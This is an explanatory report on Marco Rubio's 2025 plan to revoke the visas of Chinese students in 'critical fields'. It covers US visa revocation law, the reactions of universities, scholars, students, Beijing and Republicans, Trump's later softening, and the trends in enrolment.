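# Marco Rubio's 2025 plan to revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields

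## What did Rubio announce, and what powers did he have?

On 28 May 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Chinese Communist Party and those in what he called "critical fields". He did not define either category. *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025) reported that about 277,000 students from China were then in the country, more than from anywhere except India. Rubio made the announcement during trade talks with Beijing, a day after halting new visa interviews for all foreign students. Within two weeks, President Donald Trump said that Chinese students were welcome.

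Rubio announced the plan twice on the same evening. In a post on X, quoted in The Hill's *Rubio says US will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas from Chinese students*, he wrote that the United States "will begin revoking" the visas. A two-sentence emailed statement followed, titled "New Visa Policies Put America First, Not China", which the National Law Review reprinted in *State Department Issues ‘Put America First, Not China’ Visa Statement* (2025). In the first sentence, Rubio promised that his department, together with the Department of Homeland Security, would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, "including" those with Communist Party connections or studying in "critical fields". In the second, he promised to revise the visa criteria to "enhance scrutiny" of all future applicants from China or Hong Kong. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations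 for Chinese students* lists no other document for the policy.

The first sentence concerns current visa holders, many of them partway through a degree in the United States, and the second concerns future applicants. Rubio had wide powers over both groups, but students already in the country have some legal protection that applicants in China lack.

### Visa, student status and revocation

US law separates the visa from permission to stay. A visa lets its holder travel to a US airport or border crossing and ask to enter. Most foreign students hold an F-1 visa, while exchange visitors, including visiting researchers, hold a J-1. Once an officer has admitted a student, permission to stay depends on student status, which the Department of Homeland Security oversees through a database called SEVIS. Status lasts as long as the student follows the rules and continues the course of study. The Trump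 administration tried to replace this open-ended status with fixed stays of at most four years, but a federal judge struck the rule down on 16 November 2026 and the government appealed, according to *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 中国侨网.

Section 221(i) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of visas*, lets the Secretary of State or a consular officer revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion". The Secretary does not have to find that the student broke a rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Revocation of visas*, an officer has to notify the holder only "if practicable", and the visa stops being valid for travel once the revocation is in the State Department's computer system.

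Except over drunk driving, the State Department's manual bars consular officers from revoking the visa of someone already in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026). Such cases go to the Visa Office in Washington, which can act on "derogatory information" from another agency, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. Rubio had already set up a process for this in early 2025, called "Catch and Revoke". Homeland Security investigated foreign nationals and referred cases to the State Department, which revoked their visas, and Homeland Security could then arrest them. The cooperation that Rubio announced on 28 May was therefore already in place before he applied it to Chinese students.

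When the department revokes the visa of a student who is in the country, the student at first loses only the ability to return from a trip abroad without a new visa. The student keeps student status and can go on attending classes. But the same Act makes the student deportable. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the enforcement arm of Homeland Security, may then bring a case before an immigration judge, who decides whether the student must leave.

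In May 2025 it was less clear than a year earlier how often ICE would take that step. ICE guidance from 2010, quoted by a federal court in *Doe v. Noem*, was that revocation "is not, in itself, a cause for termination" of a student's SEVIS record. SEVP, the office that runs the database, dropped that position on 26 April 2025. Its internal *SEVIS Notice* (2025) told staff that after a revocation with immediate effect ICE "should take steps to initiate removal proceedings", and that SEVP "may terminate" the student's record once it had confirmed the revocation. NAFSA (2025), the association of international educators, pointed out that this does not cover revocations that take effect only when the holder leaves the United States. Students may have no way of knowing which kind they have received.

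The April policy may conflict with federal regulations, which list the circumstances in which Homeland Security may end a student's status. AIP notes that visa revocation is not among them. In March and April 2025, Homeland Security closed thousands of SEVIS records. Students filed dozens of lawsuits, and the government restored the records in late April. On 22 May, six days before Rubio's announcement, a judge barred Homeland Security nationwide from reversing the restoration or trying to deport those students. The State Department could still revoke visas. AIP found that, as of March 2026, the mass closing of records had not resumed.

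A student can contest a revocation in court only in a removal case where the revocation is the sole ground for removal. Congress has barred all other court review of revocations since 2004. A student who flies home therefore gets no review, and neither does one who stays but whom ICE does not try to deport. Students who do get before a judge can win. The Congressional Research Service describes a Turkish graduate student whose visa the State Department revoked in 2025 after she co-wrote an article about Gaza in a student newspaper. ICE arrested her and charged her as deportable because of the revocation. A federal judge ordered the government to reinstate her SEVIS record, and an immigration judge later ended the removal case because the government had not proved that she was removable.

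Applicants abroad are in an even weaker position. Consular officers can refuse them on many grounds, the Secretary can direct a refusal in the interests of US foreign policy or security, and courts generally decline to hear challenges from people outside the country. Rubio therefore needed no new authority to scrutinise Chinese applications more closely, but refusing a whole nationality would be more open to legal challenge. Plaintiffs in a 2026 lawsuit over a pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries argue that officers must decide case by case. The suit was still pending in July 2026.

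On 27 May, the day before Rubio's announcement, the State Department cabled its embassies and consulates to stop scheduling new student visa interviews while it prepared a closer review of applicants' social media. It had required applicants to list their accounts since 2019, and Fortune (2025) reported that the cable gave no detail of the extra scrutiny. The department lifted the pause on 18 June, according to the Presidents' Alliance's *Understanding Recent International Student Visa Revocations and Apprehensions* (2025), a guide for universities. From then on, officers were to search an applicant's online presence for hostility to American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. The pause lasted 22 days and applied to applicants from every country, so any drop in enrolment that it caused is not an effect of the China policy.

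### All Chinese students, or some?

Read literally, Rubio's first sentence covers every Chinese student, since it refers to "Chinese students, including" two groups rather than to those groups alone. *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (Axios, 2025) reports that a senior administration official also said the order applied to all students from China. The official added that the announcement coincided with the trade negotiations, saying, "Everything is connected."

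The next day, State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce said that the government was beginning to revoke the visas of Chinese students "as warranted", a qualification that Rubio had not made (Rev transcript, *State Department Press Briefing for 5/29/25*, 2025). A reporter pressed her on the word "including" and asked whether all 277,000 Chinese students should feel at risk. Bruce answered that vetting never stops and that people from China should understand that "we are looking at their visas", and she added, "If everything's fine, terrific."

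Both accounts may be true, if "applies to all" meant that officials would review every Chinese student's visa and "as warranted" meant that they would revoke some. Bruce's account deserves more weight because she spoke on the record for the department that revokes visas. But she would not say what would warrant a revocation, so students learned very little from her account.

When reporters asked which party affiliations would disqualify someone, she replied that the department does not discuss its methods. Asked about critical fields, she said that the phrase brings national security to mind, that it "could mean many things", and that the people making the decisions would settle its meaning. She was also asked what proportion of Chinese students would lose their visas, and said, "I can't answer that at all." Universities had no clearer information. Boston University's *US DOS Announces Additional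 Vetting of Visas for Chinese Students* (2025), a notice issued the same day, warned students that the department had given no guidance on how it would act, what counted as a critical field or what criteria it would apply.

Officials said more about their reasons. Bruce said that the United States would not tolerate the party's "exploitation of US universities" or the theft of American research and technology to build up China's military, gather intelligence and silence opponents. A State Department official was harsher, telling Axios that many Chinese students had arrived "with one purpose", to steal intellectual property for Beijing. The same official also spoke of a wish to "rebalance" relations with China, a diplomatic aim rather than a security one. Neither official offered evidence of how much technology students had taken back to China.

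### Two categories without a definition

A connection to the Chinese Communist Party is an imprecise test. Guerra (2025), in *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?*, put the party's membership in 2023 at 99.19 million, about 7 percent of the population. Pupils at elite schools move almost automatically from the Young Pioneers in primary school to the Communist Youth League in secondary school and university, and some then join the party, often to advance their careers. An officer who counted the Youth League as a connection could exclude a large share of the students American graduate schools most want. Even if only party members counted, the officer would still have to decide about their children. Guerra estimated that between 40,000 and 55,000 of the Chinese students in the United States have a parent in the party, by assuming that party families are two to three times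 as common among students abroad as in the population. The figure is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

Rubio did not name any of the "critical fields", so journalists had to guess. Michigan Public (2025) carried a report that he probably meant areas like semiconductor engineering or aerospace, while Wong (2025), writing in the *New York Times*, thought the phrase most likely referred to the physical sciences. Artificial intelligence is on a list of 18 critical technology areas identified by the White House's National Science and Technology Council. The list is a plausible source for the phrase, but Rubio did not cite it and nobody in the government confirmed the connection.

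Consular officers already had an older list, the Technology Alert List, which covers 15 sensitive categories and includes even certain kinds of urban planning. According to Guerra, it still governed restricted fields of study in June 2025. The choice of list greatly affects how many students the policy would reach. If "critical" meant only subjects with a reasonably direct military use, such as nuclear engineering, missile design and cryptography, Guerra estimated that the policy would reach between several hundred and 2,000 graduate students. If it meant all 18 technology areas, the policy would cover nearly all of science and engineering and more than 100,000 students.

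Guerra's overall figure was more than 150,000 of the 283,025 students from China and Hong Kong. This is close to the sum of the students in the 18 areas and the upper estimate for party families. That sum is probably too high for those two criteria alone, because many students must belong to both groups, but including the Youth League could push the total well past it. The policy is hardly a rule yet, since it might reach a few hundred people or more than half of these students. Officials could make it nearly as wide or as narrow as they liked, and change their minds without publishing anything.

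### Earlier restrictions and Rubio's record

The first Trump administration had imposed a narrower restriction. In *Proclamation 10043* (2020), Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on F or J visas if they had studied at, worked for, done research for or received funding from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", its effort to acquire foreign technology and turn it to military use. He exempted undergraduates and people in fields that would not contribute to that strategy. Rubio's statement did not exempt undergraduates, and it put students at risk of losing their visas for studying a sensitive subject, whatever their university.

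The proclamation dealt mainly with entry, but Trump also told the Secretary of State to consider using section 221(i) to revoke the visas of people already in the country who met the same description. Within months the department had revoked more than 1,000, according to a State Department spokeswoman cited in *U.S. has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (Pamuk, Brunnstrom and Woo, 2020). In the version carried by MyJoyOnline, she called these students and researchers "a small subset" of the Chinese coming to the United States. At the briefing of 29 May 2025, a reporter cited the department's 2020 figure and asked whether the new revocations would exceed it. Bruce said that the department does not release such numbers and advised caution about anyone who supplied one. President Joe Biden kept the proclamation in force, and it still applied when Rubio spoke. Guerra gives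 an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 people affected each year.

Rubio had raised the subject two years before the proclamation, as a senator from Florida. On 13 February 2018, at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2018), he asked Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, about the counterintelligence risk from Chinese students, "particularly those in advanced programs in the sciences and mathematics", as AIP recorded. Wray answered that China used "nontraditional collectors, especially in the academic setting", including professors, scientists and students. Trump later used nearly the same phrase in the proclamation to justify barring graduate students.

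In the Senate, Rubio later pushed to limit where Chinese citizens could work. A 2024 law bars them from three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, unless they have a waiver. Ambrose reported that Rubio had wanted the restriction at all 17 Department of Energy laboratories. After Rubio left for the State Department, Senator Tom Cotton and other senior Republicans took up the proposal.

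## How did universities, scientists, students and Beijing respond?

The first people to respond did so within a day, without knowing which students Rubio meant. University associations mostly asked him for details, while Asian American groups and hundreds of China scholars asked him to stop. Beijing protested but announced no retaliation. Republicans in Congress welcomed the plan, and some already wanted to go further.

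### Universities

On 30 May 2025, the American Council on Education (2025), which represents US colleges and universities, wrote to Rubio with 36 other associations. (The PIE News, a trade publication, reported 38 co-signatories in *Rubio's Chinese visa revocations* (2025), but the letter names 36.) Nearly all of the council's specific requests concern the worldwide pause in visa interviews. It asked the State Department to keep the pause short, cut waiting times, introduce any new vetting quickly and then process applications fast enough for students to arrive by autumn.

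The council was "alarmed" that Rubio planned to revoke the visas of Chinese students whom the government had already vetted and who were partway through their degrees. It expected the decision to deter many honest applicants, especially from China. But it asked only for more information "as soon as possible", not for him to withdraw the plan. It accepted the need for thorough vetting and reminded him that it had worked closely with the first Trump administration on Proclamation 10043.

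The University of California was similarly cautious. A spokesperson said that it was "concerned" and that Chinese students were vital to its research, teaching and patient care. It also had a lot of money at stake. The Los Angeles Times estimated in *Trump administration threat to revoke Chinese student visa roils California* (2025) that the university's 17,832 Chinese students could pay more than $876 million a year in tuition and fees. That is probably too high, since it assumes that they all pay the full non-resident rate, and universities often cover doctoral students' fees.

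Campus international offices had to advise students while knowing no more than the associations did. Boston University told students that a revocation inside the United States "does NOT require you to depart", and asked anyone who received a notice to report it and see an adviser. Shankar and Fritz's *Current and Incoming Students from China*, from the University of Rochester, advised students to protect their status by enrolling full-time and avoiding unauthorised work, and told incoming students to continue their paperwork. In *Revocation of Chinese student visas* (2025), the University of Colorado Boulder promised updates.

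This advice was sound but incomplete, because students who follow the rules can still have their visas revoked. Neither Boston nor Rochester said whether students should travel abroad, although doing so was the most obvious risk.

### Scientists and scholars

Researchers were mainly worried about losing colleagues. Feng (2025) interviewed several of them for NPR in *American science and technology may suffer if U.S. revokes visas*. David Ho, a virologist known for his work on HIV, said that the best Chinese researchers generally stay in America and that party affiliation "hasn't played a role at all" in his hiring. Ken Ono, who advises the University of Virginia on science and mathematics, was most worried about students who would choose to leave because they no longer felt welcome. Ho had seen a steep drop in Chinese applicants to his laboratory since Trump's first term, so Rubio's announcement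 probably added to an existing decline.

Joseph Tucker, a professor of medicine at the University of North Carolina, said that he could not do his research without Chinese students. He added that his group publishes all its findings in open-access journals. That is a good answer to the charge of theft in public health research, but a weaker one in semiconductor or aerospace engineering, where much of the value may lie in unpublished know-how.

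Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told WIRED that anyone who wanted to help China beat the United States at AI would start by disrupting "the flow of top talent" into the country, according to CSET's *Trump's Crackdown on Foreign Student Visas Could Derail Critical AI Research*. In an NPR report, WUTC's *Rubio's move to revoke Chinese students' visas sparks condemnation*, her colleague Cole McFaul called the openness of American research the country's "No. 1 advantage" in its technology competition with China, which attracts few foreign students. Both arguments depend on Chinese graduates staying in the United States, as most of those with science doctorates have done.

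On 6 June, 731 scholars and experts on China asked Rubio to pause the plan while he reviewed it and consulted people inside and outside the government. They included the political scientist Andrew Nathan and the economist Barry Naughton (Han, *Over 700 American scholars of China urge Marco Rubio*). The signatories argued that restrictions would push American-trained researchers to return home and so help China become a leading technological power (summarised in Caixin's *CX Briefing*, 2025). Trump had said the day before that Chinese students were welcome. But the Georgetown Center for Asian Law, which published the *Petition to Secretary Rubio* (2025), noted that the State Department had made no formal policy announcement, so there was still reason to ask for a pause.

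Asian American groups also objected on principle. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), which campaigns for Asian American and immigrant researchers, responded on 29 May. Its executive director, Gisela Perez Kusakawa, said that treating Chinese students with "blanket suspicion" violated "principles of fairness, due process, and our democratic values". The complaint about due process is well founded, since the law guarantees little notice or court review.

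Two weeks later the forum and three other groups led a joint letter to Rubio from 64 organisations (Asian American Scholar Forum, *Coalition of Over 60 Organizations Calls for Halt of Visa Revocation Policy*, 2025). The signatories asked him to halt the policy at once, re-evaluate it and meet civil society leaders (Asian American Scholar Forum, *Student Visa Revocation Coalition Letter*, 2025). They called it discrimination by national origin and compared it to the internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, because they considered the security justification thin in both cases. They also complained that universities could not responsibly advise students or decide on admissions when "critical fields" might include AI, quantum computing and semiconductors.

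### Students

Students already in the United States tended to stay there. Fu, Leung and Wu (2025) spoke to Zou Renge, a master's student in public policy at the University of Chicago, for the Associated Press report *Anxious Chinese students are scrambling*. She had planned to work in humanitarian aid abroad after graduating, but now intended to stay in the country and look for a job. Gan, Xiong and colleagues found the same caution in interviews for CNN's *Dreams cut short, Chinese students anxious and angry*. A student with an offer from Harvard did not dare go home for the summer, although her visa was valid for another year. David Yang, a doctoral student in theoretical chemistry, planned to cancel his winter trip.

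Yang thought that his subject might count as critical, and he feared that his membership in the Communist Youth League might count against him. (CNN gave all its interviewees pseudonyms.) Kiwi Zhang, a doctoral student in computer science, told CNN that border officers had held him for 48 hours the week before Rubio's announcement, when he returned from a conference in Asia, and had asked about his family's party membership and his own link to the league. Zhang said that they then revoked his visa and barred him for five years on suspicion of sharing research with the Chinese government, which he denied. His account is uncorroborated, but it suggests that some officers treated league membership as relevant even before the new policy.

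A few students thought about leaving. Linqin, a Johns Hopkins student who gave only his first name, told the Associated Press that he was considering it for the first time, after spending a third of his life in America. He called the plan a "new version of the Chinese Exclusion Act", the 1882 law that banned immigration from China. Representative Judy Chu, a California Democrat, made the same comparison.

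Students outside the United States looked for alternatives. Ella Liu, a mathematics undergraduate visiting her family in Guangzhou, told CNN that she might transfer to a university in Europe or Hong Kong if the policy continued. A Hong Kong consultancy was helping students with offers from American universities apply elsewhere, mostly in Britain and Australia. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, said the city would welcome any student treated unfairly in the United States, and several of its universities promised to make it easier for students from top American universities to apply.

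Some of this anxiety had causes other than the China policy. Sixth Tone described a student bound for law school at Berkeley whose immediate problem was the pause on visa interviews. She spent hours trying to book an interview and created five new email accounts to get round a failing website. A college counsellor in Shanghai told CNN that families had been showing more interest in Britain, Canada, Australia and Hong Kong since about 2018. The press interviews are good evidence of what students feared, but journalists chose whom to speak to, and most of the students described plans they had not yet carried out.

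### Beijing

On 29 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had protested to the United States over the decision, which she called "politically motivated and discriminatory". She accused Washington of using ideology and national security as a pretext, and of hypocrisy about freedom and openness. A Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would retaliate and whether the dispute would affect trade talks. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 29, 2025*, she announced no countermeasure and said only that she hoped the United States would help keep relations steady.

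David Weeks, an executive at the education company Sunrise International, gave The PIE News one possible reason for Beijing's restraint. He said China wanted to bring 50,000 American students to the country by 2030, and an aggressive response would undermine that goal. Weeks also expected "a lot of bark but not much bite" from Washington, and others in the industry suspected the plan was a tactic in the tariff negotiations.

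### Supporters

The plan's most committed supporters wanted to exclude Chinese students altogether. Senator Ashley Moody, the Republican who took over Rubio's Florida seat, introduced a bill to do so on 14 March, more than two months before his announcement. The U.S. Congress' *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* (2025) would bar Chinese nationals from receiving F, J or M (vocational) visas, or the matching status, to study or do research. It has no exceptions for undergraduates, harmless subjects or people without party ties. The bill is broader than most readings of Rubio's statement, but it would not revoke visas already issued.

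In a post quoted by Florida Politics, Moody argued mainly that China requires its citizens "BY LAW" to take part in intelligence gathering. If so, a student's subject and party membership hardly matter, which would explain why she wanted no exceptions. But a legal duty does not show how many students have spied. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank, described the duty more narrowly, as one to cooperate with intelligence officials during their investigations.

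Representative Riley Moore of West Virginia introduced the House version with five Republican co-sponsors. His office's *Congressman Moore Introduces Stop CCP VISAs Act* (2025) cited three cases. Prosecutors charged five students who had photographed American and Taiwanese troops during a live-fire exercise in Michigan. Courts convicted a University of Minnesota student who had flown a camera drone over a naval shipyard in Virginia. They also convicted a man in Chicago who had first come on a student visa and whom the Chinese Communist Party had told to recruit spies. The cases are serious, but a policy aimed at critical fields would have stopped the first two only by chance, because students of any subject can photograph a military site. The Senate bill made little progress. In June 2026, the vote-tracking page *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* (wtfvote.us) still listed its referral to the Judiciary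 Committee as the latest action.

Other Republicans backed Rubio's plan. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the student visa system "a Trojan horse for Beijing" and the announcement "exactly the kind of action we need", according to The Washington Times (2025). Jim Risch, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also praised it.

The National Association of Scholars, a conservative group of academics, supported Rubio's plan more reluctantly. Its *Statement on Trump Administration's Chinese Student Visa Policy* acknowledged that America had benefited from Chinese students and said that the group would prefer a system that screened out only Chinese agents. The group supported the broader plan because it expected China's security services to defeat any such system. It also called the plan "prudent and tailored", which is hard to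 reconcile with the plan's two undefined categories.

FDD gave the plan conditional support. In *Escalating Science and Tech Rivalry, State Department Announces Plans* (2025), Jack Burnham recommended first revoking the visas of people "credibly engaged in intellectual property theft" or connected to China's military industry. He also wanted more screening and a revival of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ended in 2022. But he warned that American AI companies depend heavily on Chinese-born researchers, and that the United States could lose its lead by targeting students who posed no clear danger.

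Burnham's position was closer to that of some of Rubio's critics than to Moody's. Nicholas Burns, President Biden's ambassador to China, told NPR that people connected to Chinese military or intelligence services should not be in the country, but called it "shortsighted" to exclude anyone with any Communist Party connection. Nine Democrats on Moolenaar's committee also took the security threat seriously and asked for a "targeted, evidence-based" response in *Krishnamoorthi, Eight Select Committee Democrats Condemn Visa Revocations Targeting Chinese Students* (2025).

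The public was also divided. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), conducted on 2 and 3 June, found 42 percent in favour of revoking Chinese students' visas and 49 percent opposed. Later in 2025, the Pew Research Center found 50 percent of Americans in favour of limiting the number of Chinese students and 47 percent against. People may be more willing to limit admissions than to expel enrolled students, but the gap is weak evidence of this because the surveys differed in wording and sample.

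### Would a list of critical fields have answered the critics?

Some objections were to the plan's vagueness, and Rubio could have met many of them by publishing a list of fields. Universities could then have told students in other subjects that their field did not put them at risk, and decided on admissions with more confidence. But the list would not have helped Yang with his Youth League membership, because "connections" to the party would still have been undefined.

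The Independent reported that Tammy Bruce defended the State Department's secrecy by saying that details could "give up our hand". That is a fair reason for hiding how officials identify a spy, but a less convincing one for hiding a list of subjects, at least for students already in the country, whose field of study the government has on record.

Other critics objected to Rubio's aim. The Asian American Scholar Forum opposed singling out students by nationality, and Beijing also called the plan discriminatory. Toner and McFaul feared the loss of researchers, and a list of critical fields that included AI would have confirmed their fears. Burns, Burnham and the committee's Democrats accepted that some students should lose their visas but thought the plan too broad. A short list of subjects with direct military uses might have partly satisfied them, but a list of all 18 of the White House's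 critical technology areas would not have.

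## What became of the policy after Trump softened it?

The administration seems not to have withdrawn Rubio's plan or carried it out on a large scale. Trump began playing it down within two days, and he was still defending Chinese students a year later, when he was in Beijing. The number of Chinese students in the United States kept falling at about the same rate as before the announcement. Visas for Indian students, whom Rubio had not threatened, fell much further.

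### Trump's statements

On 30 May 2025, a reporter asked Trump what message he had for foreign students. Trump answered, "Well, they're going to be OK," according to Shi in *Trump's attempt to calm foreign students adds to US visa confusion*. He added that the government just wanted to "check out the individual students we have". This was closer to the case-by-case review Tammy Bruce had described than to Rubio's promise to revoke visas "aggressively". But the question was about foreign students in general, and Trump did not say what would happen to Chinese students.

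Trump spoke more warmly of Chinese students in a June phone call with Xi Jinping. According to AP's *Trump saying 600,000 Chinese students could come to the US*, China's foreign ministry reported that he said the United States "loves to have Chinese students". On 11 June he made the students part of a trade deal. He wrote in a social media post, reproduced in the Los Angeles Times' *Rubio vowed to revoke Chinese student visas* (2025), that China would supply magnets and rare earths, and in return the United States would provide "what was agreed to, including Chinese students using our colleges and universities". He added that this "has always been good with me!"

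The newspaper asked the State Department whether Rubio's comments still applied and got no answer. Some students were not reassured. A recent Chinese graduate of Georgetown University told The Wire China after the post that she still felt "very panicked".

Trump made his best-known remark on 25 August, during a meeting with South Korea's president. Reporters had been asking about North Korea, and Trump moved on to Xi, tariffs and then Chinese students. "We're going to allow their students to come in," he said, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, and he put the number at "six hundred thousand students." He did not explain the figure, which was more than twice the number then in the country.

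At a Cabinet meeting the next day, a reporter reminded Trump of Rubio's announcement and asked both men to clarify the policy. Only Trump replied, according to the official transcript in GovInfo's *Administration of Donald J. Trump, 2025* (2025). He said that he was "honored" to have the students, that the government checked who they were, and that "Marco wants that", adding, "We're in the same position." His main argument was financial. He said that without foreign students the college system "would go to hell very quickly", and that struggling colleges would suffer rather than the best ones. Rubio does not appear to have explained in public, then or since, how his announcement fits with Trump's welcome.

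Many of Trump's supporters were angry. The activist Laura Loomer and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene rejected the idea of admitting more Chinese students, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon said there should be no foreign students at all "for the moment". On Fox News, the presenter Laura Ingraham complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about "600,000 spots that American kids won't get". Lutnick answered that Trump was taking a "rational economic view" and claimed 15 percent of American universities and colleges would close without these students.

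Ingraham's objection assumes that the number of places is fixed. That may be roughly true of the most selective colleges, but not of the rest. *Trump defends Chinese students in the US*, a trade article republished by BUILA, cites research finding that Chinese students drove the growth of American master's programmes in science and engineering, and so created places for other students, including Americans.

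On 28 August (the date given by The Blaze), the White House tried to calm the dispute. Fox News' *White House clarifies Chinese student visa announcement* quotes an official who said that Trump was not proposing an increase, that the figure "references two years' worth of visas", and that this was "simply a continuation of existing policy". Lora Ries, director of the border security centre at the conservative Heritage Foundation, questioned the explanation.

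She was right to, because 600,000 visas over two years does not fit the number being issued. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) quotes a count by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, of 61,075 student visas issued to Chinese nationals in 2024. Two years at that rate would be about 122,000 visas. Even if the count leaves out some months or types of visa, it is unlikely to be too low by a factor of five. The official may have doubled the number of students enrolled, which gives about 555,000 but counts most of them twice. Townhall's *White House Clarifies Trump's Remarks on Chinese Student Visas Amid Backlash* gives a different version, in which the 600,000 were visas "already in the system", but that is also about twice the number of students. The official also did not say whether "existing policy" included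 Rubio's revocations.

In a November 2025 interview with Laura Ingraham, Trump defended admitting foreign students on financial grounds. "It's not that I want them, but I view it as a business," he said, as The PIE News (2025) reported. He warned that halving their number would "destroy" the university system. Yet a month earlier his administration had sent universities a proposed compact that would cap foreign students at 15 percent of undergraduates and students from any one country at 5 percent.

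In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing and repeated the argument to Sean Hannity of Fox News. He now put the number of Chinese students at 500,000, still about twice the real total, and called it "a very insulting thing" to tell a country that its students were unwelcome. When Hannity raised the possibility of "nefarious intentions", Trump said, "we worry about that", but added that each country does things to the other. The full exchange is in Senate Democrats' *Transcript Sean Hannity Interviews President Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026).

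Trump also told Hannity on 14 May that the subject of students "didn't come up today", though it "came up last time". He did not say which earlier meeting he meant. If his account is right, Xi may have stayed silent because he had little left to complain about. The remarks drew another protest from Greene, who had by then left Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump stirs up controversy over China's involvement in US colleges and farmland*.

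### Trade leverage or national security?

Trump's post of 11 June is the best evidence that the administration used Chinese students as leverage. In a post that also covered tariffs and rare earths, he listed the students among the things the United States would give China, and in August he mentioned them again when discussing tariffs and magnets. The timing of Rubio's announcement also fits. An official told Axios that day that "everything is connected," just after a federal court had temporarily blocked most of Trump's tariffs on China. Grace Zhu of the education research company BONARD told The PIE News that restricting visas, or threatening to, could be a "tactic" in the tariff negotiations. Delegates at NAFSA's 2025 conference, however, speculated that the announcement was meant mainly for American voters.

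The security motive is also credible. In 2018, long before these trade talks, Rubio raised the risk from Chinese students and campaigned to remove Confucius Institutes, which China funds, from campuses in Florida. The concern extended beyond Republicans. AP noted that Kurt Campbell, President Biden's deputy secretary of state, had said he would like Chinese students to come for the humanities and social sciences, "not particle physics". Rubio is therefore unlikely to have invented the danger to help the negotiators.

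But the State Department was poorly prepared to act on the plan. *'It's wild'*, a news report, quoted an anonymous department official as saying that embassies had not yet received instructions for carrying it out the day after the announcement. The plan may have been a threat made for effect, or just announced in haste.

The two readings are compatible because Rubio probably wanted the restriction for security reasons, while Trump did not much want it and was willing to trade it away. The June post is strong evidence of what Trump did with the plan, but weaker evidence of why Rubio announced it. Rubio had given way to Trump before. As a senator he had been a leading advocate of banning TikTok, but Axios observed that he had kept his concerns about the app to himself since joining an administration that was delaying the ban.

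If Trump gave up the threat to revoke visas in exchange for magnets, he could make it again if China stopped supplying them.

### What did officials do?

The State Department appears never to have published criteria for "critical fields" or for connections to the Chinese Communist Party. There is no public count of the Chinese students whose visas it revoked under the plan, and it has not formally withdrawn the plan. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project classifies the statement of 28 May 2025 as a final policy that took effect the same day, and lists no later step.

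Bruce had said the department would not release numbers, so this does not prove that nobody lost a visa. The closest available figures cover students of every nationality. The government had revoked more than 6,000 student visas by August 2025, according to BUILA's *Trump pushes for 600,000 Chinese students in the US*, and about 8,000 by November, more than double the number for 2024.

Many of these revocations had nothing to do with China. The Los Angeles Times reported that thousands of students had lost visas in the spring of 2025, some for offences as minor as speeding, and most of the spring had passed before Rubio announced his plan. Even if all 8,000 students had been Chinese, they would have been less than 3 percent of the 277,000 Chinese students in the country, and the real share was surely much smaller. By November 2025, the department had not carried out anything like the mass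 revocation that Rubio's wording allowed.

The policy may have become more active since Trump softened it. In August 2026, an administration official described a plan to revoke up to 200,000 visas on a rolling basis, which experts considered largely performative, according to *Trump administration plans to revoke up to 200,000 visas, official says* (Martínez-Beltrán, 2026). That figure covers foreigners' visas in general, so it doesn't show how many Chinese students might lose theirs.

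A month earlier, in July 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote to Rubio urging him to cancel every F-1 and J-1 visa held by Chinese students and to stop issuing new ones until the government had reviewed its vetting. This went much further than his original plan. Prokerala's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas* quotes the letter at length. Her request would have made little sense if Rubio had already revoked most of these visas.

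Luna based her case for cancelling all the visas on election interference. A week before, Trump had declassified intelligence records and accused China of acquiring 220 million American voter files. He had defended Chinese students two months before that. Luna called the student visa system a "potential vector" for Chinese influence and said that cancelling the visas would be "necessary and proportionate". But she described cyber espionage, which does not require anyone to enrol at an American university, and the passages quoted from her letter do not link any student to it. Rubio does not appear to have answered her publicly.

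### Did the announcement reduce student numbers?

Chinese enrolment was already falling before Rubio's announcement, from a peak of 372,532 in 2019/20, just as the pandemic began, to 277,398 in 2023/24. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026), which gives the results of the annual Open Doors count, reports 254,458 Chinese students in 2025/26, the first academic year after the announcement, 4 percent fewer than the year before.

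A 4 percent fall implies about 265,000 Chinese students in 2024/25, between 4 and 5 percent fewer than the year before. The decline therefore did not speed up after the announcement, and about nine-tenths of the fall since the peak had already happened by then.

The Star's *Bucking right-wing base, Trump defends Chinese students in US* (2026) also cites China's weaker economy, its improving universities and a perception that Trump's America is hostile as reasons for it. The economist Gaurav Khanna told the Los Angeles Times that China began expanding its university system around 2000 and doubled its number of universities within about a decade. A student who might once have paid for a second-tier American university now has a good alternative at home.

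Total enrolment, however, responds slowly to changes in policy. Most of the students Open Doors counted in 2025/26 had probably arrived before the announcement, and nearly a quarter of the Chinese total were on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign students work in their field, usually after graduating. A policy that deterred applicants would first reduce the number of new students. New enrolments from all countries fell by 18 percent that year, while total enrolment fell by 3 percent.

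Visa figures respond faster. The Center for Immigration Studies' counts for China come from LaChance, and its counts for India come from The College Fix's *Indian, Chinese student visas cut in half under Trump* (2026).

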